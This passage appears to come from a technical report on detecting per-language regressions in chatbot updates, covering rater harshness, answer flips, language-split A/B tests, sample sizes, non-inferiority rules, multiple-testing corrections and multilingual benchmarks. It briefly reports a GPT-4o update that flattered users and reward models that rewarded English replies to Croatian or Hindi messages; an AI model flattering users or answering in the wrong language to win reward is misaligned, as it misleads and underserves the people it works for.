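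Side-by-side preferences protect against differences in raters' harshness better than thumbs-up/down ratings do. If a person's harshness takes *h* off every score, and two answers deserve *a* and *b*, the difference between their scores is (*a* − *h*) − (*b* − *h*) = *a* − *b*, so the harshness cancels out. A reward model trained only on such pairs, each rated by one person, cannot directly learn that Croatian speakers are harsh raters.

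Harsh ratings could also do damage even when every answer is in the right language. Developers sometimes keep only highly rated answers as examples for the next round of training. If the cut-off is 0.7 for every language, most English answers pass and most Croatian ones don't, so the next model learns from fewer good examples in Croatian.

All of this depends on whether rating habits differ between languages. Survey researchers have long reported that people in some countries choose the ends of a scale, or agree with a statement, more readily than people in others, habits they call response styles. But that research mostly concerns questionnaires with several steps from "disagree" to "agree", while chatbot users can only choose thumbs up or thumbs down. Chatbot users also choose when to rate, which survey respondents don't. No chatbot company appears to have published its approval rates by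 language, so the harsh-rater mechanism remains a plausible hypothesis.

If published ratings showed 60% approval for Croatian answers and 90% for English ones, Croatian speakers might be harsher raters or the Croatian answers might be worse, and the ratings alone couldn't separate the two. A developer can test its reward model more directly by having professionals translate a few hundred good English conversations, both questions and answers, into Croatian and comparing the scores. If the translations are faithful and natural but score much lower, the reward model is penalising the language. The developer can also pair the Croatian questions with the original English answers. If the score goes up, the reward model creates a dangerous incentive to answer Croatian questions in English.

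### A flat average with many changes underneath

A total can also stay almost the same within a single language while many individual answers change. The clearest published example in a language other than English again comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B on the Dutch part of INCLUDE, a multiple-choice benchmark of regional knowledge. Accuracy rose by 0.36 percentage points. Of the 551 questions, the newer model corrected 67 that the older one had got wrong, but missed 65 that the older one had got right. The net gain was two questions, although 132 answers (24%) changed between right and wrong.

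This doesn't mean that Llama became worse in Dutch, where its accuracy rose slightly. The update also may not have caused all 132 flips, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Liu and colleagues don't report a rerun of the old model, but other tests of the same or very similar models allow an estimate of how many flips a rerun would have produced.

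How much a model's answers vary between reruns depends heavily on how the model is run. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, a rerun should change nothing. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, confirmed this for Llama-3-8B on their own machines without speed optimisations. A hosted copy at the same setting gave the same answer in all ten runs to 96% of public relations questions but only 22% of college maths questions.

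Answers change more between reruns at temperatures above zero. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same general-knowledge questions ten times. The model chose the same option at least nine times on 79% of the questions at a low temperature and on 50% at a high one. Its accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point from run to run, so stable accuracy doesn't mean that individual answers are stable.

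*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) allows a more exact estimate. Cacioli ran both Llama models ten times on 2,000 English questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, at a medium temperature. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the chance that two runs disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Based on the accuracy and consistency Cacioli reports, we would expect a rerun to flip about 10% of the answers for Llama 3 and 13% for Llama 3.1, or between 57 and 69 answers on 551 questions. If Dutch questions behave like these English ones, and if the Huawei test used a similar temperature, chance alone could produce about half as many flips as Liu and colleagues counted.

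Cacioli repeated every question to look for changes too large to be luck, using a method from clinical psychology for deciding whether a patient has really improved. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but performance reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. These shares are approximate, because the paper gives the number of reliably changed questions as 426 in one place and 591 in another. A single run at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did find were within the range of chance.

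Cacioli also found that the losses were uneven across subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. If gains don't always carry over between subjects in English, there is little reason to assume they always carry over between languages.

For the same pair of models, Sheng and Lu report that Llama 3.1 wrongly answered 277 of the 951 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. That is 29%, but it isn't directly comparable with the Dutch result because the two figures have different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on such "negative flips", divides them by all the questions in the test. By that definition, the rate is 9% on the English test and 12% on the Dutch one. The update seems to have changed answers to a similar degree in both languages, and nothing here suggests that it harmed Dutch in particular.

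The two English tests disagree on whether the update helped. Cacioli found a gain of 1.6 points, while Sheng and Lu found a loss of 0.6 using a different selection of questions and another way of reading off the answers. For a small update, such choices can determine whether the overall score rises or falls. Small updates may also cause the most flips. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on making new versions more compatible with old ones, found that more answers went from right to wrong when the overall gain was smaller.

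All these Llama models are small and more than two years old. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were much steadier, choosing the same option at least nine times out of ten on 87% to 99% of questions. A current chatbot would probably change fewer of its multiple-choice answers on a rerun than Llama-3-8B did.

Ordinary chat replies are longer and have no single correct option. If the overall metric is a win rate from a model judge, the judge adds its own noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict flips 14% of the time on average when it repeats a comparison of the same two answers.

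A team can measure the noise by running the old version twice and counting the flips in each language before it looks at the new version. It also has to check the direction of the flips. If the Dutch test had ended with 40 questions fixed and 92 lost, there would still have been 132 flips, but Dutch accuracy would have dropped by more than 9 points. In an equally weighted average over the 18 languages that Liu and colleagues took from INCLUDE, the drop would have been about half a point.

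## Splitting the live A/B test by language

A company that already runs A/B tests can look for per-language regressions by splitting the results by language. It compares Croatian speakers who got the new version with Croatian speakers who kept the old one, then does the same for every other language.

The best argument for this approach is that it measures how people respond in real use. A student in Bangkok who wants help with an essay will react to clumsy Thai whether or not anyone at the company thought to test for it. Random assignment also works within each language, so Croatian speakers who get the new version differ from those who get the old one only by chance and by the update. Harsh raters are about equally common in both groups, so they don't bias the comparison.

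Other differences between languages also don't affect a comparison within one language. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment on chatbot design in several countries, had to rescale the length of users' messages within each country because languages differ in how many tokens they need. Comparing Thai conversations on the old model with Thai conversations on the new one doesn't require this adjustment.

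Splitting the results of an A/B test can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes a test of a new layout at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The effect was below average in English-speaking countries and above average elsewhere. From this difference, Snap learned that the layout favoured non-English content and suppressed good content in English. The example is only indirectly relevant to chatbots, because Snap was testing a layout and compared countries rather than languages.

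Splitting the results by language can't reveal a regression that the metric doesn't measure. OpenAI concluded that the A/B tests of its flattering GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to show the flattery in enough detail. If Korean users don't rate answers lower for sounding stilted, a separate figure for Korean won't show that the answers have become more stilted.

### Sorting users into languages

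Before the test, the team should decide how to group users, using only information the update can't have changed. For existing users, a good choice is the language they wrote in most during the previous month. For new users, it can be the language of their first message, which they write before they see any reply. Xie and colleagues also define their groups by facts that precede the test, such as a user's country or age.

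Grouping results by the language of the reply can hide a regression, because the update may have changed that language. Suppose each version receives 10,000 messages from Croatian speakers. The old version answers all of them in Croatian and satisfies the user 80% of the time. The new version answers 9,000 in Croatian, equally well, and 1,000 in English, which satisfies only 10% of those users. Satisfaction among Croatian speakers falls from 80% to 73%. But if the team groups results by the language of the reply, Croatian stays at 80%, and the 1,000 bad replies are counted with millions of English ones, where they barely change the average. If the new version switches to English mainly on hard questions, the Croatian figure could even go up.

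Grouping by the language of each message can cause a milder form of the same problem. A Croatian speaker who keeps getting English answers may give up and write in English, leaving the Croatian group because of the fault the team is looking for.

Some users are hard to assign to a language. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of chat logs from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used the free language identifier langdetect. The tool often mislabels mixed text and Hindi or Urdu written in Latin letters, so the researchers recorded only whether a conversation was in English or, for Brazil, in Portuguese. An A/B test that used the tool's labels for every language could split Hindi speakers across several groups. The team could check the labels against the locale and a sample of messages, and put people who write Hindi in Latin letters in a separate group.

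The team should also check that each language group has the expected split between versions. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes this as a standard quality check at Spotify. If the two versions should have equal numbers of Hungarian users but one has 10,400 and the other 9,600, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Something has probably gone wrong with the assignment or the logging, and the team can't trust the Hungarian result until it finds the cause.

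### How much data one language needs

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest change that a test of a given size will find with a stated probability. It is conventionally calculated at 5% two-sided significance and 80% power. This significance level means that when nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. This power means that the test finds a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. These settings correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which add up to 2.8, and the sample-size formulas use the square of that sum, 7.84.

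For a win rate, where each user sees both answers side by side, the number of comparisons is

*n* = 7.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the win rate if the versions are equally good and *d* is the change to detect. To find a fall from 50% to 47%, a language needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 2,200 comparisons. This assumes no ties. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties and each counts as half a win, the results vary less and about 1,700 are enough.

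Thumbs-down ratings need far more data, because they come from two separate groups of users and each group adds its own random error. If the rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each arm of the test (the users of one version) needs

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Detecting a rise in the thumbs-down share from 5% to 6% of ratings requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.01², or about 8,100, rated replies per arm. If users rate 1% of replies, the test needs about 810,000 replies per arm in a single language.

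Most languages won't reach that number quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's usual A/B test for its AI characters gives each arm 10% of traffic for a week. A language would need nearly 1.2 million replies a day to reach the number in that time. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that when models scored poorly in a language, people generally used it less than a hundredth as often as English. This was true even of Arabic. A chatbot with 50 million English replies a day would have fewer than 500,000 in such a language. These were early adopters, and non-English use has grown since, but many languages are still likely to fall short.

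A longer test would collect more data, but few companies would delay an update for three months to get a result for Latvian. Live tests are also scarce. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that each experiment on the Meta assistant they studied uses up traffic, takes seven days to produce a result and competes for a limited number of slots.

The team can also rearrange the formula to find what effect the test can detect with a language's existing traffic. For a win rate near 50%, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4/√*n*. With 20,000 comparisons it is 1 percentage point, but with 300 it is about 8, so the win rate would have to fall to about 42% for the test to detect the drop reliably.

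This calculation should come before the test. *Spotify's New Experimentation Platform (Part 2)* (Spotify, 2020) describes a planning tool that requires a minimum detectable effect for every metric an experiment is meant to improve. A chatbot company could require the same for each language, and would know in advance which languages need another kind of check.

### What should block a release

A test that finds no significant drop in Latvian may have had too few Latvian users to detect one. The team can instead require evidence that Latvian has not become much worse. It first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it will tolerate, and then releases the update only if the confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) excludes any larger loss.

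The invented results below use a margin of 3 points, so a win rate below 47% is unacceptable.

| Language | Comparisons | Win rate | 95% interval | Loss of more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10,000 | 50.6% | 49.6% to 51.6% | Ruled out |
| Spanish | 20,000 | 49.2% | 48.5% to 49.9% | Ruled out, though a small loss is likely |
| Polish | 2,200 | 48.8% | 46.7% to 50.9% | Possible |
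| Slovenian | 300 | 49.0% | 43.3% to 54.7% | Possible |
| Thai | 5,000 | 45.0% | 43.6% to 46.4% | Very likely |

A team that looked only for significant drops would pass Polish and Slovenian along with German, and would flag Spanish, where the loss is probably real but small. The non-inferiority test passes German and Spanish, fails Thai, and is inconclusive for Polish and Slovenian.

If the two versions are equally good, a language needs the same 2,200 or so comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin. A 6-point margin needs only about 540, and a 1-point margin needs 19,600. A company may therefore be tempted to widen the margin until it has enough data. With 300 comparisons, the margin would have to be about 8 points, and by accepting it the company would agree in advance to ship an update that loses 58 of every 100 comparisons in Slovenian.

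Spotify combines both kinds of test. Under the rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, the company ships a change only if at least one target metric has improved, every guardrail metric (one that the change must not harm) has passed its non-inferiority test, no metric has significantly deteriorated, and no quality check has failed. Spotify reports that 42% of experiments are rolled back after guardrail regressions, in *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?*, a page on the site where it sells its testing software. A chatbot company could treat each language as a guardrail.

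A single pass-or-fail rule would still leave the team without a decision on languages like Slovenian, where the test is inconclusive. *AgentX* (2026), a paper on automating experiments with recommender systems, describes a more flexible design in which severe deterioration blocks the release, moderate warning signs go to a person for review, and some metrics are only monitored. In the example above, the Thai result would block the release and the Polish result would go to a reviewer. The team should also check Slovenian by another method, since the A/B test provided almost no information about it.

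### False alarms across fifty languages

Testing 50 languages at the 5% level gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the tests are two-sided, that figure includes apparent improvements, and the chance of at least one false regression is about 72%. Most harmless updates would still seem to damage some language.

Xie and colleagues simulated 30 groups in which the treatment had no real effect. Testing each group separately at the 5% level wrongly flagged three of them as different.

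The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 languages, each is tested at 0.1% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But each language needs about 2.2 times as much data for the same power, because the 1.96 in the earlier calculation becomes 3.29, and (3.29 + 0.84)² is about 17.1 instead of 7.84. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% then takes about 4,700 comparisons, and the thumbs-down test needs nearly 1.8 million replies per arm.

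The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Xie and colleagues adopted at Snap, limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The team computes a p-value for each language, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with its limit, *k* × *q*/*m*, where *q* is the tolerated share of false alarms. It then flags the language with the last p-value within its limit and all the languages before it.

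With 50 languages and *q* at 5%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0017, 0.0028, 0.0035 and 0.012, the first four are within their limits and the fifth is above its limit of 0.005. If no later p-value is within its limit, the procedure flags four languages. Bonferroni would flag only the first. In Xie and colleagues' simulations, too, Bonferroni missed many more real differences.

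To use their method for release decisions, a chatbot company needs to change it to compare the new version with the old one in each language. The method currently tests whether a group differs from the average effect, which is useful for understanding an experiment. But if the new version wins 56% of comparisons overall and 51% in Polish, Polish is below average but hasn't become worse. If it wins 47% in every language, none of them differs from the average, yet all have become worse.

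If the release rule requires every language to pass a non-inferiority test, the significance level needs no correction for the number of languages, as Schultzberg and colleagues prove. A harmful update can be released only if it passes the test in the language it harms, and adding tests in other languages can't make that more likely. However, each added test gives a harmless update another chance to fail. With ten independent tests, each with 80% power, the chance that a harmless update passes all of them is under 11%. With 50 such tests, one per language, it is about 1 in 70,000.

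To restore an 80% chance of passing overall, the rule needs 99.6% power in each language, which takes about 2.7 times the original sample, or 5,900 comparisons, more than Bonferroni requires. A company could reasonably demand this proof for its 10 or 15 largest languages and use Benjamini-Hochberg to flag possible regressions in the rest. It can then retest the flagged languages on new data, correcting only for those few tests.

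### Borrowing strength from other languages

The methods so far ignore results in other languages when evaluating Latvian. Partial pooling uses a hierarchical model to combine each language's result with the average over all languages. The more data a language has, the less the average influences its estimate.

In the simplest version, the true win rates vary around an average *μ* with a standard deviation *τ*, and a language's observed rate *y* has a standard error *s*. The pooled estimate is

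*μ* + *w*(*y* − *μ*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

Suppose the average win rate is 52%, languages' true rates typically differ from it by 2 points, and the new version wins 44% of comparisons in one language. The estimate of that language's true rate then depends on how many comparisons it has.

| Comparisons | Observed win rate | Weight on the language's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
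| 20,000 | 44% | 97% | 44.2% |
| 2,200 | 44% | 78% | 45.8% |
| 300 | 44% | 32% | 49.4% |

Pooling works well for ordinary variation. Among many small languages, a few will have terrible results by luck, and pooling pulls those results towards the average. This reduces false alarms without a separate correction, and the pooled estimates are usually closer to the truth than the raw figures.

But the 44% might be real. If the language with 300 comparisons is Latvian, and Latvian speakers do prefer the new version only 44% of the time, the statistical model has shrunk a 6-point loss to 0.6 points. Its estimated chance that the win rate is below the 47% margin is only about 7%. An ordinary test of Latvian alone would have flagged the loss, with an interval from about 38% to just under 50%.

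The cause is the assumption that win rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On that assumption, a true rate of 44% is four standard deviations below the average and almost never happens. Per-language regressions may not follow a bell curve. An update can leave 49 languages almost untouched and make the chatbot reply in English to users writing in the fiftieth.

The model can allow for such cases. Suppose instead that one language in 20 has a serious fault, with win rates around 42%, give or take 4 points. The same 300 comparisons now give a nearly one-in-three chance that Latvian is one of those languages, which would justify asking a few Latvian speakers to read some answers. This result depends on a guess about how common serious faults are, and no public data would help a company make that guess. A cautious team would look at both the pooled and unpooled figures,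 and would not use the pooled figure to dismiss signs of a fault in a small language.

### Repeated looks, repeat users and bilingual users

A team that checks the results every day and stops at the first significant drop will raise too many false alarms. Checking the results ten times at even intervals, with a 5% test each time, gives a false-alarm rate of about 19%. Across 50 languages, at least one false alarm is practically certain.

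Group sequential tests solve this by making each look stricter. In one common version with ten looks, a result has to reach a significance level of about 1% at each look, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues use such tests only to detect deterioration and quality problems, and wait until the end of the experiment to judge improvement and non-inferiority. That would suit a language split, since a team should stop early if Thai users are getting gibberish but can wait until the end to declare Thai safe.

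The sample sizes above also assume that every rating is independent, which isn't true if one person gives several. Someone who dislikes the new version may press thumbs down 20 times, and those 20 ratings contain much less information than one rating each from 20 people. If users give *m* ratings each and the correlation between one user's ratings is *r*, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many ratings. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.2 times as many, which raises the 8,100 ratings per arm to almost 18,000.

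The problem is worse when a few people supply most of the data. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, 530 long-term users contributed 78% of the classified conversations. The paper compares groups with a user-clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of users, keeps all of each user's conversations, and recalculates the result. The spread of the recalculated results shows how uncertain the original result is. An A/B test can use the same method within each language, but the estimate will still be unreliable for a language with only a few dozen active raters.

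Bilingual users complicate the grouping. If the team assigns people to their main language, someone in Manila who writes 80% of their messages in English and 20% in Tagalog counts as an English speaker. A Tagalog regression then affects only a fifth of this person's messages and is hard to see in the English total. To catch it, the team can run a second analysis of everyone who wrote at least a few messages in Tagalog in the month before the test, whatever their main language. The groups then overlap, so their results aren't fully independent. Benjamini-Hochberg still works under certain kinds of positive dependence, but the team can't assume that its groups meet that condition.

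A bad experience in one language may also carry over to another. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025), bilingual participants used an AI writing tool in both English and Spanish. Those who started in Spanish used the tool less, even after switching to English. The experiment was small and involved writing persuasive texts, so the effect might not appear in ordinary chats. If it does, a regression in Spanish could reduce some people's use of the chatbot in English, and a test that measured only their Spanish messages would understate the damage.

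### Published results by language

No maker of a major general-purpose chatbot appears to have published A/B results by language. The closest example comes from Airbnb, which tested a new version of its customer-support assistant for guests and hosts. The new version uses one model to decide what to do and another to write the reply. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the assistant transferred users to a human agent at their request.

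| Language | Replies, old and new | Old version | New version | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,824 and 7,830 | 5.24% | 2.80% | −3.06 to −1.83 |
| Spanish | 931 and 1,024 | 4.83% | 3.22% | −3.36 to +0.14 |
| French | 154 and 179 | 6.49% | 2.23% | −8.71 to +0.19 |

Only the English drop is statistically significant. A second measure, how often the assistant offered a human agent, fell significantly in all three languages. The data are too weak to show that the effect is the same in English as in the other two languages combined, though Zhao and colleagues infer this from the overlapping intervals. The improvement in Spanish and French could be anywhere from 2.2 points smaller than in English, which would leave almost no improvement, to 1.3 points larger. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because Airbnb assigned users at random but analysed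 individual replies.

A longer run with about 139,000 sessions per arm gives better evidence. The share of users who solved their problem without a human agent rose by 1.77 percentage points in English and by 1.80 in Spanish and French together. The combined figure could still hide a loss in French, because about 85% of that group's replies in the shorter test were Spanish.

Airbnb's platform supports 11 languages, but seven, including German, Japanese and Thai, stayed on an older bot during the experiment, and Portuguese had no traffic on the assistant during the week in the table. The system also translates messages and replies, and transfer rate is a weak measure of how natural the Spanish was. The results are still unusually open, and they show how sharply the amount of data drops after English.

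Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* shows why results by language would be useful. Seven of the eight versions Meta deployed after launch increased engagement in A/B tests, but the published gains are averages over all users. Meta also found from live traffic that its model was answering Hindi users in English, and traced this partly to a reward model that favoured English answers to Hindi messages. After Meta added training examples and corrected the reward model, the failure rate on a deliberately hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%. Nie and colleagues don't say which versions had the fault or whether harsh ratings had caused the bias, so it isn't clear whether this was a regression or whether an A/B test split by language would have caught it earlier.

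## Running a multilingual test suite on both versions

Meta would probably have noticed sooner that its model was answering Hindi users in English if it had sent each new version a few hundred Hindi messages before launch.

A multilingual test suite is a fixed set of prompts in many languages with a fixed method for scoring the answers. The developer runs the old and new versions on it and compares their results in each language. The test works without exposing anyone outside the company to bad answers. The developer also decides how many prompts each language gets, so Latvian, which might supply only 300 comparisons in a live test, can have as many prompts as English. Engineers can repeat the test after a fix, or run it on last year's version under the same conditions.

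A test suite finds only the faults that its prompts trigger and its grading detects, and the grading fails more often than one might expect.

### What to put in the suite

Most suites start with questions that have one right answer, such as school maths or multiple-choice exam questions, because a program can mark thousands of them. These questions can show that a new version understands Telugu less well than the old one, but they don't test how the model writes. For example, a model can choose the right option for a Thai question, explain its choice in English, and still get full marks.

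A suite also needs instructions whose results a program can check, such as "answer in three sentences". Some of these need adapting to the language. A word limit is hard to check in Thai or Japanese, and a Korean suite should test whether the model keeps the level of politeness the user asked for.

Open-ended requests, such as a letter to a landlord, are closest to what people do with a chatbot. They are also the hardest to score, since a native speaker or a model judge has to compare the answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones. An improvement like that could occur in English but not in Korean, and only open-ended Korean prompts would show this.

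Finally, the suite needs prompts that test the language of the reply, with the expected language recorded for each one.

A developer can assemble much of the test suite from public material for the largest languages, but not for most others. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. The ten languages with the most resources have tests in a median of 14 out of 15 task categories, while the 160 with the fewest typically have tests in one to three. Forty-eight of the languages (22%, not 37% as the paper states) appear in only one dataset each. In the group with the least data, translation and sentiment classification make up more than half of the tests, and instruction following about 1%. A company that wants to test chat in one of these languages will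 have to write its own prompts.

### The public benchmarks

The best-known multilingual benchmarks descend from MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Languages | Origin of the questions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 14 besides English | Professional translations of MMLU | Knowledge specific to the places where people speak the language |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | MMLU again, in a mixture of human and machine translations | Uneven translation quality |
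| Global-MMLU-Lite | 16 | A small selection from Global-MMLU | Too few questions to detect small drops |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | Harder English questions, in machine translations that experts checked | The same as for MMMLU |
| INCLUDE | 44 | Local exams in the original language | Different questions in each language |

None of them tests whether a model writes well or replies in the right language.

In an audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of the dataset-language combinations were translated from English, native speakers wrote another 36%, and the rest were partial adaptations. Translation is quicker and puts the same question in every language, so a researcher can compare a model's Hindi with its German. But translated prompts often don't sound like what a native speaker would type, and they carry over the concerns of the English original.

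A regression test compares Hindi on the old version with Hindi on the new one, so it matters much less whether the Hindi and German prompts match. Translated questions still help with diagnosis. If a score falls in Tamil but the same questions cause no trouble in 13 other languages, the problem is probably with the model's Tamil. A drop on INCLUDE's Dutch questions could instead mean that the model knows less about the Netherlands. A sensible suite would have both translated and native questions, with native prompts at least for the chat section.

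Newer benchmarks test agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual test of coding agents, compares recent models with their predecessors. OpenAI's newer model gained 31.9 points on average, Google's 5.3 and Anthropic's 3.4. Even the best model failed 36.9% of its attempts. The benchmark also reports pass rates by language, which are needed to find per-language regressions.

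### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The Llama figures given at the start come from the Language Confusion Benchmark, Marchisio and colleagues' test of which language a model replies in.

1. The model receives about 2,600 prompts in 15 languages, with 100 to 300 per language, and should answer each in the language of the prompt. This is the monolingual half.
2. It also receives about 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language, for example with "Reply in Turkish". This is the cross-lingual half.
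3. The model writes up to 100 tokens in reply to each prompt.
4. A program splits each reply into lines and runs the language identifier fastText on them. A reply with even one line in the wrong language fails.
5. A second check looks for stray words in the replies that passed. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, it searches for English words from a dictionary, leaving out capitalised ones, which are often names. In languages with the Latin alphabet, it searches for characters from other scripts.

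These checks produce two scores:

line-level pass rate = replies with no wrong line / all replies

word-level pass rate = replies with no wrong line and no stray word / replies with no wrong line

The word-level rate can mislead a team comparing versions, because it leaves out replies that failed the line-level check. Suppose the old version has a line-level rate of 90% and a word-level rate of 95%, and the new one has 70% and 99%. The word-level rate has risen, but the share of replies that pass both checks has fallen from 85.5% to 69.3%. This share is the product of the two rates, and it is the safer figure for a release decision. Marchisio and colleagues instead combine the rates with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. By that measure, a model that answers only 1% of Arabic prompts in Arabic, with no stray words in those replies, scores about 2%.

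In 2024, the best models were nearly perfect when they only had to answer in the language of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo had a line-level pass rate of 99.3%, and its successor GPT-4o had 98.9%. Answering in a different language was harder, especially with complex prompts. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the time on simple prompts but 82.1% on complex ones. Command R passed about 86% of the time when "Reply in French" stood alone at the beginning or end of the prompt, but only 69% when the request was part of a sentence, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

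Two of the paper's experiments imitate changes made in chatbot updates. In one, an untuned version of Command R received further training on English examples only. Its monolingual line-level pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, and then to 74.3% after training on English preferences. When 10% of the examples were in other languages, the rate rose to 98.3%. A developer could therefore make a chatbot worse in many languages by training it further on good English data alone.

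The other experiment changed only how the model was stored. Companies often round a model's numbers to save memory, a technique called quantization. When Command R+ was rounded to 4 bits, the average line-level pass rate fell only slightly, from 99.3% to 98.8%, but the Indonesian rate fell from 97% to 91%. Indonesian had only 100 prompts, so the difference is six replies, and fastText may have misclassified some Indonesian as Malay. The drop doesn't prove a regression, but it would be worth a closer look before a release.

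The suite should also use the same settings as the real product. At a temperature of 0.3, 93.9% of Command R's Japanese replies that passed the line check had no stray English. At 1.0, 74.5% did (72.0% in the text of the same paper). A team that tests at a lower temperature than the product uses, to get stable results, could miss a fault that users see regularly.

The benchmark also can't detect when a model keeps answering in German after the user has switched back to English, because every conversation is one message long. It excludes messages that mix languages and requests for code, maths and lists. Because of the 100-token limit, a version that writes shorter replies has fewer chances to make a mistake and may look better for that reason alone.

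Researchers still use the benchmark, but later scores aren't always comparable. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* puts four worked examples before each prompt, which changes the task. *TLPO* reports a "word pass rate" that measures the percentage of words that pass, whereas the 2024 metric of the same name measures the percentage of replies that pass. If one word in 1,000 is wrong at random and replies are 100 words long, 99.9% of words pass but only about 90% of replies do.

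*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports more recent figures for commercial models from a different test, based on the translation benchmark FLORES. The test counts replies with misplaced Chinese or Japanese characters and replies with misplaced Latin letters.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
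| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Newer models have replaced all of these models, but the figures are still useful for deciding how large a test suite should be. If the old version puts stray Chinese characters in 0.57% of its replies and the new one doubles that rate, an 80% chance of detecting the increase requires about 4,100 replies from each version. A few hundred prompts per language are enough to find a model that answers in English instead of the prompt's language, but far too few to reliably detect such an increase in stray characters.

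### Why both versions should answer the same prompts

Suppose both versions answer the same 400 Polish questions. The old version gets 328 right and the new one 312, a drop of four percentage points.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 298 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 58 |

A team that sees only the two totals has to treat them as coming from independent samples. The difference is then 1.41 standard errors (p ≈ 0.16), and most teams would attribute it to chance.

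In a paired comparison, the team looks at each prompt separately. On 356 of the 400 questions, the two versions were both right or both wrong, and those questions say nothing about which version is better. The other 44 do. If the versions were equally good, each of the 44 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

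*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (30 − 14) / √44 = 2.41,

where *b* is the number of answers that went from right to wrong and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. The p-value is about 0.016. With so few changed answers, some statisticians prefer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which gives 0.023. Either way, the evidence for a regression is much stronger than the totals suggested.

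The gain comes from removing the differences in difficulty between prompts. Some questions are hard for any model, and the unpaired test counts that variation as noise although both versions faced the same questions. The fewer answers that change, the greater the advantage. The number of prompts needed for 80% power is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × *f* / *d*²,

where *f* is the share of answers that change and *d* is the drop to detect. If 11% of answers change, as in the Polish example, finding a three-point drop takes about 960 prompts. Without pairing, it would take about 2,800.

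Pairing can also prevent a false alarm. On the Dutch questions that Huawei's MADE system examined, 67 answers improved and 65 got worse. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.86, so there is no evidence that overall performance in Dutch changed.

For small languages, the test cannot detect a drop of only a few replies. With 100 prompts and no improvements, five new failures give an exact p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. The drop of six Indonesian replies after quantization would therefore be just significant if six replies had failed and none had improved, but not if seven had failed and one had improved.

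A team that tests 50 languages also has to allow for false alarms, as in an A/B test. A p-value of 0.016 for one language, such as Polish, may not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. But the result is easier to check than in an A/B test, because the team can run both versions on a few hundred new Polish prompts the same afternoon.

### Asking the same question several times

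McNemar's test remains valid when a model runs at a temperature above zero, because the randomness produces changes in both directions. But it makes a real drop harder to detect.

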